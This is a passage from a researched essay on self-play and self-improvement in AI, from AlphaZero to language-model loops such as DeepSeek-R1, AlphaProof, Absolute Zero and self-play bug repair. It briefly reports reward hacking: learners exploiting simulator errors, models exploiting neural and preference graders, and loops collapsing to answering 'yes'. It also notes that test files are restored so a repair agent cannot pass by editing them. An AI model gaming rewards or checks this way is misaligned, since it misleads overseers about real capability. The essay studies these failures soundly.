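| Picking up objects with a robot | Approximate | Usually | No | Yes | To a limited extent |
| Negotiating a business deal | No | Often late and disputed | Only in part | No | No |

An exact simulator that takes little compute to run makes practice almost unlimited. In the comments on *A Data limited future* (Hobson, 2022), one reader argued that self-play provides limitless data, and another replied that this holds only for things one can practise efficiently. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. If 1,000 laboratories each ran one experiment a day, they would need about 120 years to run that many experiments. Mathematics and much of software don't have this problem because the work itself can be done on a computer.

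Outside games, an inaccurate simulator can be worse than a slow one. Hobson points out that a human engineer tries to stay where a simulation is accurate, while a learning program gets its reward just as easily by finding where the simulation is wrong. A simulator for designing fusion reactors would have to cover a huge range of designs, predict each one correctly and use little enough compute to allow millions of attempts. MuZero showed that a program can learn its own simulator, but it still got the results of its play from the real game.

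**A clear result** is more common than an exact simulator, but it may not measure what people care about. A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what a mathematician meant to ask. Hobson expected formal proofs to suit self-play, and thought it would be harder to learn to translate between formal statements and ordinary mathematics, which needs human examples. Software tests can miss bugs. AI research is hard to judge by score alone, because a collection of tricks can do well on a benchmark without being a real advance.

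**An opponent with opposite aims** makes the difficulty rise automatically. Jang, the robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it also simplifies the search, because a position's value for one player gives its value for the other. Competitive games provide such an opponent, as do some contests between attackers and defenders in computer security. In a negotiation, however, both sides can gain, and a model practising against copies of itself might learn habits that fail with strangers. Amplification and distillation can also work without an opponent, as when MuZero learned single-player video games through search, but something else then has to provide tasks of suitable difficulty.

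Short attempts give a system more results to learn from and make each result easier to interpret. At 0.4 seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero could finish a 150-move game in a minute. A model can often repair a small program in minutes, but a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. By then, thousands of decisions may have affected the outcome, along with unrelated events.

**A search that reliably improves each step** is probably the rarest of these properties. In an early warning, *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, John Langford of Microsoft Research noted that people had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search works unusually well in Go. The search can fail even in Go. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang describes a program that resigns so often that it loses the ability to evaluate the end of a game. The search then carries the bad evaluations back to earlier moves and can recommend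 a worse move than the network's initial output.

### Why tree search has not carried over to language models

Jang learned the value of tree search through a bug. Jang's code trained the network to copy the moves of whichever side won, instead of training it to match the search at every position. The program improved until it won about half its games against KataGo, then plateaued.

Jang explains this with an example. Two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and in one game the winner finds a move that is better than its usual play. Copying the winners gives 15,000 moves to learn from, 150 from each game. Only one of those moves is an improvement, and the results don't show which one. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

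Tree search avoids this problem by suggesting a better move at every position, including those from lost games. Jang compares it to teaching a self-driving car that has strayed onto the side of the road, because there is still a right way to steer from there, however bad the earlier steering was.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so one could treat each token as a move. *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Dwarkesh Podcast's set of study cards for an episode, says this does not work well because the number of possible continuations is practically unlimited and it is very hard to tell whether a half-finished line of reasoning will succeed.

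The first problem is severe. A Go player has at most 362 choices per move, counting the pass, while a model that chooses from 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but a great many are sensible, and many of the sensible ones express the same idea in different words.

AlphaZero's search also depends on visiting the same moves repeatedly, because it uses visit counts to choose which move to explore next. If each branch is a whole thought, the model will hardly ever write the same one twice. Almost every branch it has tried then has a count of one, so the counts no longer distinguish the branches, and each branch's average value comes from a single visit. Using single tokens as branches restores repeated visits, but Jang suspects the search would then favour obvious next words over thoughts that lead to a solution.

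The second problem affects how far ahead the search has to look. In Go, the value network means the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. Jang found that 50,000 random games on a small board were enough to learn a good value function, which partly carried over to the full-sized board. Half a proof is much harder to judge than a Go position, because a strange detour may contain the key idea and a tidy argument may depend on an early mistake. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried tree search for its R1 reasoning model and explained in its paper why it did not use the method.

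Developers mostly replaced tree search with ordinary RL on complete answers, which makes every token in the better answers more likely. In the podcast, Jang suggested that developers treat an answer as a single action because scoring it token by token would make the updates noisier. Jang (2026) retracted this soon afterwards in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*.

The correction is easiest to see in symbols. Let *S*ₜ be the change to the weights that makes token *t* more probable, *T* the number of tokens and *R* the total reward. Treating the whole answer as one action gives the update

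*R* × (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_T).

Treating each token as an action gives

*G*₁*S*₁ + *G*₂*S*₂ + … + *G*_T*S*_T,

where *G*ₜ is the reward earned from token *t* onwards. If the only reward comes at the end, every *G*ₜ equals *R* and the two updates are identical. If there are rewards along the way, the second update is less noisy. Suppose three steps earn rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The first formula multiplies every step by 2, while the second multiplies them by 2, 1 and 1, so the later steps get no credit for a reward that came before them. Jang concludes that developers score whole answers because they lack a good way to score individual tokens.

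Long answers produce noisy updates under either formula. The variance of an update depends on each token's contribution and on how every pair of contributions varies together. An answer of 10,000 tokens has almost 50 million pairs, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the answer's length. Subtracting the average score and using a very large number of attempts both help, but neither shows which step was crucial, which tree search can do in Go.

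Reasoning models now do some of their searching inside the answer. A model can try an approach, backtrack when it fails and try another, all in one long piece of text. This resembles AlphaZero's search, but AlphaZero also learns to predict the result of its search in one quick guess. RL on whole answers instead makes successful reasoning more likely, including the false starts, and does not by itself teach the model to skip the reasoning.

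Other methods can also produce a better target for each step. Jang describes one from video games such as StarCraft, where ordinary tree search is impractical. Developers train a separate player to beat one fixed opponent, then use its choices to train the main player. Jang also thinks some form of forward search could return for language models, perhaps first in mathematics, because mathematical arguments branch and backtrack in a more game-like way than business negotiations do.

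### Whether a checker is enough

Perhaps a general system doesn't need most of Go's special properties. A model that sometimes succeeds can learn without an opponent, a tree search or an exact simulator of the world, as long as a checker can recognise its successes.

A checker turns repeated attempts into a form of amplification. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The checker picks out the successes and training makes them more likely, which is distillation. Without a checker, the model would have no reliable way to choose among its 100 answers. If its success rate were only 0.001 per cent, a batch of 100 attempts would contain a success only about one time in a thousand, and the model would have very little to learn from. Pre-training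 on human text matters so much to these loops because it raises the initial success rate.

This reply is persuasive for mathematics and much of programming, where checking an answer is far easier than finding it. It also weakens the argument that language models must stop improving because they cannot copy AlphaZero's tree search. Learning from whole answers wastes a lot of information, but developers can make up for some of this loss by having the model make more attempts.

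Proof checkers and software tests cannot grade legal advice or judge a negotiation. If every field needs its own checker, self-training will spread only as fast as people or AI systems can build good ones, which is another form of Hanson's objection. Yudkowsky's emphasis on simple, general methods supports the opposite view, since one model might learn habits from checkable work, such as testing an idea and backing out of a mistake, that help it everywhere else. The analogy with Go cannot settle this, because AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game and never had to transfer what it learned between them.

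## What theory says about learning from one's own feedback

The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training program are both short, yet running the program filled a network with megabytes of chess knowledge. Information theory seems to rule this out. Suppose a program computes new data *Y* from existing data *X*, and *W* is something one wants to know about. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that

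*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A model's practice data comes from the model itself, so by this argument practising on it should teach the model nothing.

### Computation and information

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) traces the puzzle to an assumption that learners have unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out the best move in every chess position as soon as it had the rules, so playing games would teach it nothing. A real learner has to do the computation, and the results are new to it. Similarly, anyone who knows what a prime number is has complete information, in the theory's sense, about the ten-thousandth prime, but most people would need a computer to find it.

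Their proposed measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Take every program *P* that can assign a probability to the data *X* within the time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

Here |*P*| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program. The epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum. The second term is the part that looks random to this learner.

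Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30's output is so close to noise that the models made no progress. On rule 54 the models kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short and take the same computation to run, so computation creates something to learn only in some processes, evidently including Go. Finzi and colleagues also point out that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for any other task.

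No amount of computation can supply a fact that never enters the loop, such as who won yesterday's local election. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove a version of this. Let *X* be what the model is trying to learn and *P*ₜ the model at round *t*. If the model trains only on data it generated itself, then

*I*(*P*ₜ₊₁; *X*) ≤ *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*).

The proof applies to any training algorithm. It assumes that the loop's random choices are independent of *X* and that no outside information about *X* enters the loop. External data breaks the second assumption, as does a checker with access to the right answers.

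The inequality doesn't limit learning to prove theorems, because whether a mathematical statement follows from given axioms is not uncertain in the theory's sense, so both sides are zero. It does limit what a loop can learn about medicine or politics, where the right answer depends on facts about the world. A loop can escape that limit by testing its ideas on the world, but a single pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information.

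### The gap between generating and verifying

A model without a checker can still learn from its own judgement if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a number. Let *J*(*f*) be the average true score of the answers that a model *f* gives. A judge *g*, which may be the same model, gives each answer *y* to a question *x* an estimated score *û*(*x*, *y*), and a function *w* turns the score into a weight. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a filtered model, *f*[*w*(*û*)]. The generation–verification gap is

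gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*)]) − *J*(*f*).

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and its own check accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64 per cent of the kept answers are right, compared with 40 per cent of the original set, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

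Training on the filtered answers then improves the model by at least the gap minus ε, where ε is the error in copying those answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Determining whether the gap is positive is harder and requires experiments. As in RL, the answers also have to vary.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question. On trivia it was below one percentage point for every size of Qwen-2, a family of open models, even though the largest answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly. Checking adds little on trivia because a model has either learned a fact, such as who wrote a given song, or it hasn't. They also tried small sudoku puzzles, since a completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. The model still has to be able to do the checking, however, and filtering did almost nothing for the smaller Qwen-2 models, while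 it raised the largest from about 9 per cent correct to 26 per cent.

Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and judge. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger generator narrowed it, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A loop that improves a model's answers therefore also makes them harder to judge. When they repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of every size they tried.

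### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term "sharpening" to describe how a model can improve from its own feedback without adding information. The model's first answer is often not the one it would rate highest, and training makes it more likely to give its highest-rated answer first.

The theorems use the simplest rating, the probability that the original model gives to an entire answer. This is easy to calculate for a given answer, but finding the most likely answer can be intractable when answers are long. Choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always find it. Suppose a model starts an answer with word A 60 per cent of the time and then chooses equally among three endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 20 per cent. It starts with word B the other 40 per cent of the time and then uses the same ending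 nine times in ten, so that answer has a probability of 36 per cent. Choosing the most likely first word leads to A, although the most likely complete answer starts with B.

Let *y*\*(*x*) be the answer to question *x* that the original model rates highest. Huang and colleagues define a new model as (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of questions, it gives *y*\*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − δ. The cost of getting there depends on the coverage coefficient,

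*C* = E[1/π(*y*\*(*x*) | *x*)],

where π is the original model. If the preferred answer turns up once in 50 attempts on every question, *C* is 50. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to *C*. Simply training on the best of many samples comes close to this limit, provided that the network can represent the resulting distribution of answers. RL that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes manage with fewer samples, but the proof requires further assumptions about the family of models.

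None of these theorems implies that the preferred answer is correct. That is a separate assumption, and the evidence for it is encouraging but mixed. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. For each question, they drew 50 answers and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often worked better than choosing the most likely word at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved their scores.

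Sharpening resembles AlphaZero's amplification and distillation, but AlphaZero kept correcting its evaluations using the results of finished games. In the sharpening theory, the original model supplies the ratings throughout, so the loop can at best give the answers that model already rated highest.

### A majority vote worked through

The same limit appears in a simple sum. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and training rewards whichever answer is in the majority. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

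*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

The three terms are the chances of getting five, four and three right answers. For *p* = 0.6 they are 0.078, 0.259 and 0.346, which add up to about 0.68. An idealised model assumes that each round of training makes a single answer right as often as the majority vote was before that round. Putting the new value back into the formula then gives the accuracy after the next round.

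| Rounds of training | Question that starts at 60% right | Question that starts at 40% right | Average accuracy | Chance that two answers to the same question agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 91% |

The model becomes much more consistent but no more accurate on average. Accuracy can improve if the model starts out mostly right. For example, if it starts with 60 per cent accuracy on 70 questions and 40 per cent on another 30, its average accuracy would rise from 54 to 68 per cent in three rounds. It could never pass 70 per cent, because the majority answer was initially right on only 70 of the 100 questions.

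On the question that starts at 40 per cent, the loop also lowers the chance of getting at least one right answer in five attempts from 92 to 22 per cent. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. Song and colleagues found that repeated rounds of self-improvement raised pass@k for small *k* and lowered it for large *k*.

Real training can turn out better or worse than the sum implies. A model might learn a method from questions it gets right and use it to correct its answers to others, an effect the sum leaves out. It might also learn to answer "yes" to everything, because that produces perfect agreement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, reports that majority-vote rewards have helped real models at first and then led to sudden collapse.

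With a checker, accuracy also improves on the question that starts at 40 per cent, because training keeps the right answers even when they are in the minority. Chen and colleagues ranked the signals used in the papers they surveyed, from formal verifiers (the strongest) to a model's unaided assessment of itself (the weakest), and observed that stronger signals broadly went with larger improvements.

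### Model collapse

The best-known warning about self-generated data comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they studied what happens when each generation of a model learns to imitate the output of the last, with no grading. Rare material disappears first, an effect they called model collapse.

A word that makes up one in every thousand words of a text has about a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000 words. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without the word will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. It also shows that when one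 repeatedly refits a bell curve to *n* samples drawn from the previous fit, the curve's spread shrinks to almost nothing in about *n* rounds.

These results assume that each generation trains only on its predecessor's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. Another remedy is to filter the output. Song and colleagues cite work in which a reliable verifier prevented the decline.

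Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reserved the word for errors that grow without bound, and treated the same result as evidence that collapse had not happened. In an earlier language-model experiment by Shumailov's group, the error also levelled off, at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on conditions that developers don't create in practice, but they still consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

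The loops in this literature train a model to reproduce a human distribution, so every sampling error takes it further from the target. In checked self-play, the model is instead trained to succeed at a task, and the checker rejects most errors before the model can learn from them. AlphaZero kept getting stronger while training only on its own games, which would be the worst case for a model trained to imitate people. The loss of rare material still matters, because an unusual but correct way of solving a problem can disappear just as a rare word can.

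### Self-play with a proof checker

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which checked self-play can keep expanding. In the system it studies, a conjecturer proposes theorems and a prover tries to prove them. The paper treats theorems as points in a graph and connects two of them if every prover in the class under study is about as likely to prove one as the other.

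The prover first trains on theorems with known proofs. The conjecturer then steps from each of these theorems to a random neighbour. The system discards any neighbour that the prover is too unlikely to prove. For each remaining neighbour, it samples proofs until the proof checker accepts one. The prover then trains on the newly proved theorems, and the cycle repeats.

Whether this grows quickly depends on the shape of the graph. For any finite set of theorems *A*, let deg(*A*) be the total number of connections its members have, counting each member separately, and let |∂*A*| be the number of connections that lead out of the set. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that

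deg(*A*) ≤ κ|∂*A*|

for every such set. However much the prover has mastered, at least a fraction 1/κ of the connections must still lead somewhere new. Let ε be the largest share of its training theorems on which the prover may fall short of a fixed success rate. If ε < 1/(2κ²), then with high probability the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially. The guaranteed growth per round is a factor of

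((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

If each theorem has three neighbours and the graph branches for ever without looping back, κ is 3 and ε must be below about 5.6 per cent. With ε at 2 per cent, the guaranteed number of theorems grows by nearly 8 per cent per round and doubles roughly every nine rounds. If the theorems instead form a single endless chain, only two connections lead out of any stretch, however long, so no κ works. The prover can add at most one theorem at each end per round.

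Chen and Li's example of neighbouring theorems has a similar weakness. Solving a discrete logarithm problem means finding the exponent to which a number *g* must be raised to equal a given target. Multiplying the target by *g* increases the exponent by 1, so each problem has a very similar neighbour. But the problems form a circle, and a prover that moves around it one step at a time never speeds up.

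The proof also assumes an initial stock of proved theorems, a way of finding neighbours, and training that works reliably on theorems like those in the training set. Perhaps its strongest assumption is that neighbouring theorems never differ sharply in difficulty, even though the graph keeps branching. Chen and Li do not show that real mathematics has this structure. Their result does not apply to a field where progress depends on an idea that no small variation on known theorems would reach.

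A prover could also prove more theorems without learning more mathematics, for example by proving exponentially many theorems that are all long sums. Chen and Li note this problem in earlier systems, whose conjecturers produced longer and more convoluted statements instead of deeper ones. They therefore propose counting the theorems within a few steps of anything the prover can already prove, which favours knowledge spread across many areas. Their growth theorem does not guarantee that this count will grow.

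### When updates stop teaching

Wang and colleagues offer a way to detect when a loop has run out of new material. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly this small model predicts the next round's text, compared with the text it trained on. If ℓ(*D*) is its average prediction error per token on data *D*, the learnable information gain of round *t* is

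*C*ₜ = ℓ(*D*ₜ) − ℓ(*D*ₜ₋₁).

If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, the gain *C*ₜ equals the change in entropy (unpredictability) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If both rounds have the same distribution, the gain is zero even when the small model fits badly, because its errors cancel.

Wang and colleagues describe three phases, in which the gain is positive while accuracy rises, approaches zero as accuracy levels off, and stays near zero as accuracy falls. To prove that the gain declines, they assume that successive rounds differ less and less and that the change in entropy does not increase, so they assume much of what they set out to explain. They also argue that continued training then amounts to the model copying its own most confident answers. This argument is approximate and assumes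 the model has already fitted the previous round well.

In Wang and colleagues' main example, a loop on competition mathematics, the gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43 per cent in round 4 before falling to 29 per cent by round 15. They state that this loop checked answers against the correct ones, so a grounded reward does not by itself prevent a decline. Across six training methods, stopping once the gain had stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46 per cent, compared with 39 per cent after all 15 rounds. Choosing the best round with hindsight would have given 47 per cent.

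The gain measures novelty rather than correctness, so a loop would score well if it began producing new kinds of wrong answers or if its output became more random, like the rows from rule 30. A low gain is therefore a better reason to stop than a high gain is to continue. When the gain ran out, Wang and colleagues added outside mathematics problems, chosen to resemble the ones the model was getting wrong, and the model's average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points.

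## Experiments on tasks with an automatic checker

Researchers evaluate a training loop by giving a model problems whose answers a program can check, letting it practise, and then testing it on problems it has not seen. They have done this with language models since about 2022. In the early experiments, the model only attempted the problems. In later ones it also wrote them, and in some work from 2026 it built or adjusted the environment it practised in.

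### Human problems, the model's own attempts

STaR, introduced by researchers at Stanford and Google in 2022, used a language model with 6 billion parameters (weights). The model wrote out its reasoning for each question in a human-made set. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The trained model scored 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, compared with 60 per cent for the same model trained to answer directly. ReST-EM, from Google DeepMind in 2023, applied a similar filter to larger models in mathematics and programming. Training on the models' own checked solutions worked better than training on human-written ones.

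DeepSeek did this on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL alone, starting from a base model and without showing it worked examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. A program judged correctness by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running code against tests. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network as the grader because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

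Each update used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The rule compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, as in the earlier example of a training step, but then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model.

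Training lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 71.0 per cent for average accuracy and puts the base model at 671 billion parameters.

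The model's answers grew much longer during training, as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Accuracy jumped after about 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so part of the gain came from allowing longer reasoning. Some of the early gain probably came from learning the required answer format, which a base model has not been trained to use.

People wrote the problems, the reference answers and the tests, as well as the text from which the base model had learned mathematics. The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which made it awkward to use. For its main model, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and a reward based on preferences. It used the preference reward for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates because the model began to exploit it in longer runs, whereas the checker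 had remained reliable for 10,400 updates.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is the most similar of these systems to AlphaZero. It proves theorems in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step of a proof. A Lean proof consists of short commands called tactics, and after each one Lean returns exactly what remains to be proved. Lean therefore works much like the rules of a game, determining the new position after each move and when the proof is finished.

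That makes tree search much more practical than for ordinary text. A network with about 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need, and the search uses both to choose what to explore next. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, so the hardest part determines how promising the approach is. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof then trains its network on what the search finds.

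AlphaProof has no opponent to keep its tasks at the right difficulty, so it needs a very large number of problems, and people have written few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still useful practice. Before the main training run, which took about 80,000 TPU-days, AlphaProof's network had already trained on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs.

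For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training at test time. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them while it keeps attempting the original, so at this stage the system generates its own curriculum for a single problem.

People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It failed on the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 matched a silver medal, one point short of gold. Contestants get nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof spent up to three days on one. The result was still strong evidence that AlphaZero's method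 could work in a field with no opponent and unlimited possible moves, as long as the checker was exact.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed human-written problems from the training loop. A single language model both proposes and solves the problems, and Python provides the checker. Every problem is built from a program, an input and the program's output for that input.

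Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. Given the list 1, 2, 4, it returns 20. The solver can then face three kinds of task:

- In **deduction**, it sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output, 20.
- In **abduction**, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. The list 2, 4 would also count as correct, because the checker runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
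- In **induction**, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The checker tries that program on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

For each deduction or abduction task, the proposer looks at six earlier examples and writes a program and an input that differ from them. Python runs the program to get the right answer. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it. Zhao and colleagues started the process with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, though the model could have started without it.

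The solver earns 1 for a right answer, with penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of eight trial attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise.

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. The formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, but those usually produce eight failures and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

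(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸,

which is highest when *p* is about 0.26. So the proposer does best by setting tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent, by comparison, kept the chance of success near a half.

Zhao and colleagues trained the general and Coder versions of Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters. Coder had already trained on much more code. After up to 500 updates, they tested both models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which closely resembled the training tasks. They compared both with models of the same size trained by RL on human-made problems, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and CodeR1.

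| Model | Human-made problems used in RL | Coding average | Maths average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before RL | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model + Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General model + Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder model, before RL | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder model + Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model + CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

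The Coder model trained without human-made problems had the best overall score, by 1.8 points, but the choice of starting model helped. When both methods started from the general model, the method that used 57,000 human-made problems did better. Several models trained specifically on mathematics also beat both Absolute Zero models in that subject. Overall, self-made Python puzzles seem to have been about as useful as tens of thousands of human-made problems.

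Absolute Zero's training on code also improved mathematics, raising the maths averages by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while RL on human-made programming problems raised them by only 0.65 points on average. Predicting what a program will do requires careful step-by-step work, which may be why training on it helps with mathematics.

A model's gain depends heavily on how capable it already is. The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-made problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to the data used in the loop, and the loop still starts from a pre-trained model.

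One experiment also casts doubt on how much the proposer's reward matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and the model proposed problems without being rewarded for good ones, the general model's overall score fell by just 1.4 points. It fell by 3.5 points when they used only deduction tasks, so the variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than skill at setting problems.

### Proofs in place of tests

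Testing a program on a few inputs can miss mistakes. A sorting program, for example, might pass every test but fail on a list with repeated numbers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust. Each problem is a formal specification, which states the allowed inputs and what must be true of the output. The solver writes both the program and the proof. If Verus accepts them, the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

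In each round the solver makes ten attempts at every problem. Wilf and colleagues then retrain the original model on the accepted solutions, keeping at most one per problem. They don't penalise rejected attempts, because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs. The proposer's weights stay fixed, but its instructions change each round. They include twelve existing problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's latest results, and specify how difficult the new problem should be.

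The model had 3 billion parameters, and the main experiment took about 24 hours on eight graphics chips. After training that started from 274 problems of human origin, the model solved 25.3 per cent of a separate set of 78 problems on the first attempt. The same method without new problems reached 11.0 per cent, and prompting a model with 50 worked examples, without training it, gave 6.5 per cent. On the original 274 problems, self-play reached 65.6 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent without new problems. The model trained directly on those problems but was never given human-written solutions to them.

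Wilf and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. When the system accepted every solution, right or wrong, the 65.6 per cent score fell to 31.8 and the 25.3 per cent score fell to 11.3. Those scores are close to the ones without any new problems, so the new problems barely helped without the checker. The other parts mattered less. Always showing the proposer the same examples lowered the average score across all the tests by 10.6 per cent, and removing the difficulty labels lowered it by 5.6 per cent. The labels controlled difficulty only roughly, since the solver succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at "easy" problems and 36 per cent at "hard" ones.

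Repetition also helped. With the total fixed at 1,000 new problems, the model solved 21.0 per cent of the original set when all the new problems came in one round, and 42.3 per cent when they came in five. Writing new problems in response to the solver's progress is evidently better than writing them all in advance.

As in theorem proving, the proposer could fill the training set with trivial problems. Only the difficulty labels and the request for new problems counteract this.

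### Planting bugs and repairing them

Real software is larger and messier than these exercises. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a 32-billion-parameter model practise on existing software projects. Each project came with the other software it needs to run, but with no list of bugs and no instructions for running the tests.

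In its first role, the model explores the project, works out how to test it and plants a bug, usually by deleting a substantial piece of code or undoing an old change. It also weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. The system then checks that the original tests pass on the original project, that enough of them fail once the bug is in, that the weakened tests hide at least some of the failures, and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug.

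In its second role, the same model is given the broken project and the tests it removed in its first role, and has to make all the tests pass. The system restores the original test files before grading, so the model can't succeed by editing them. If a repair fails, the resulting project, now broken in a different way, can become another problem. Such bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make when they try to fix something they only partly understand.

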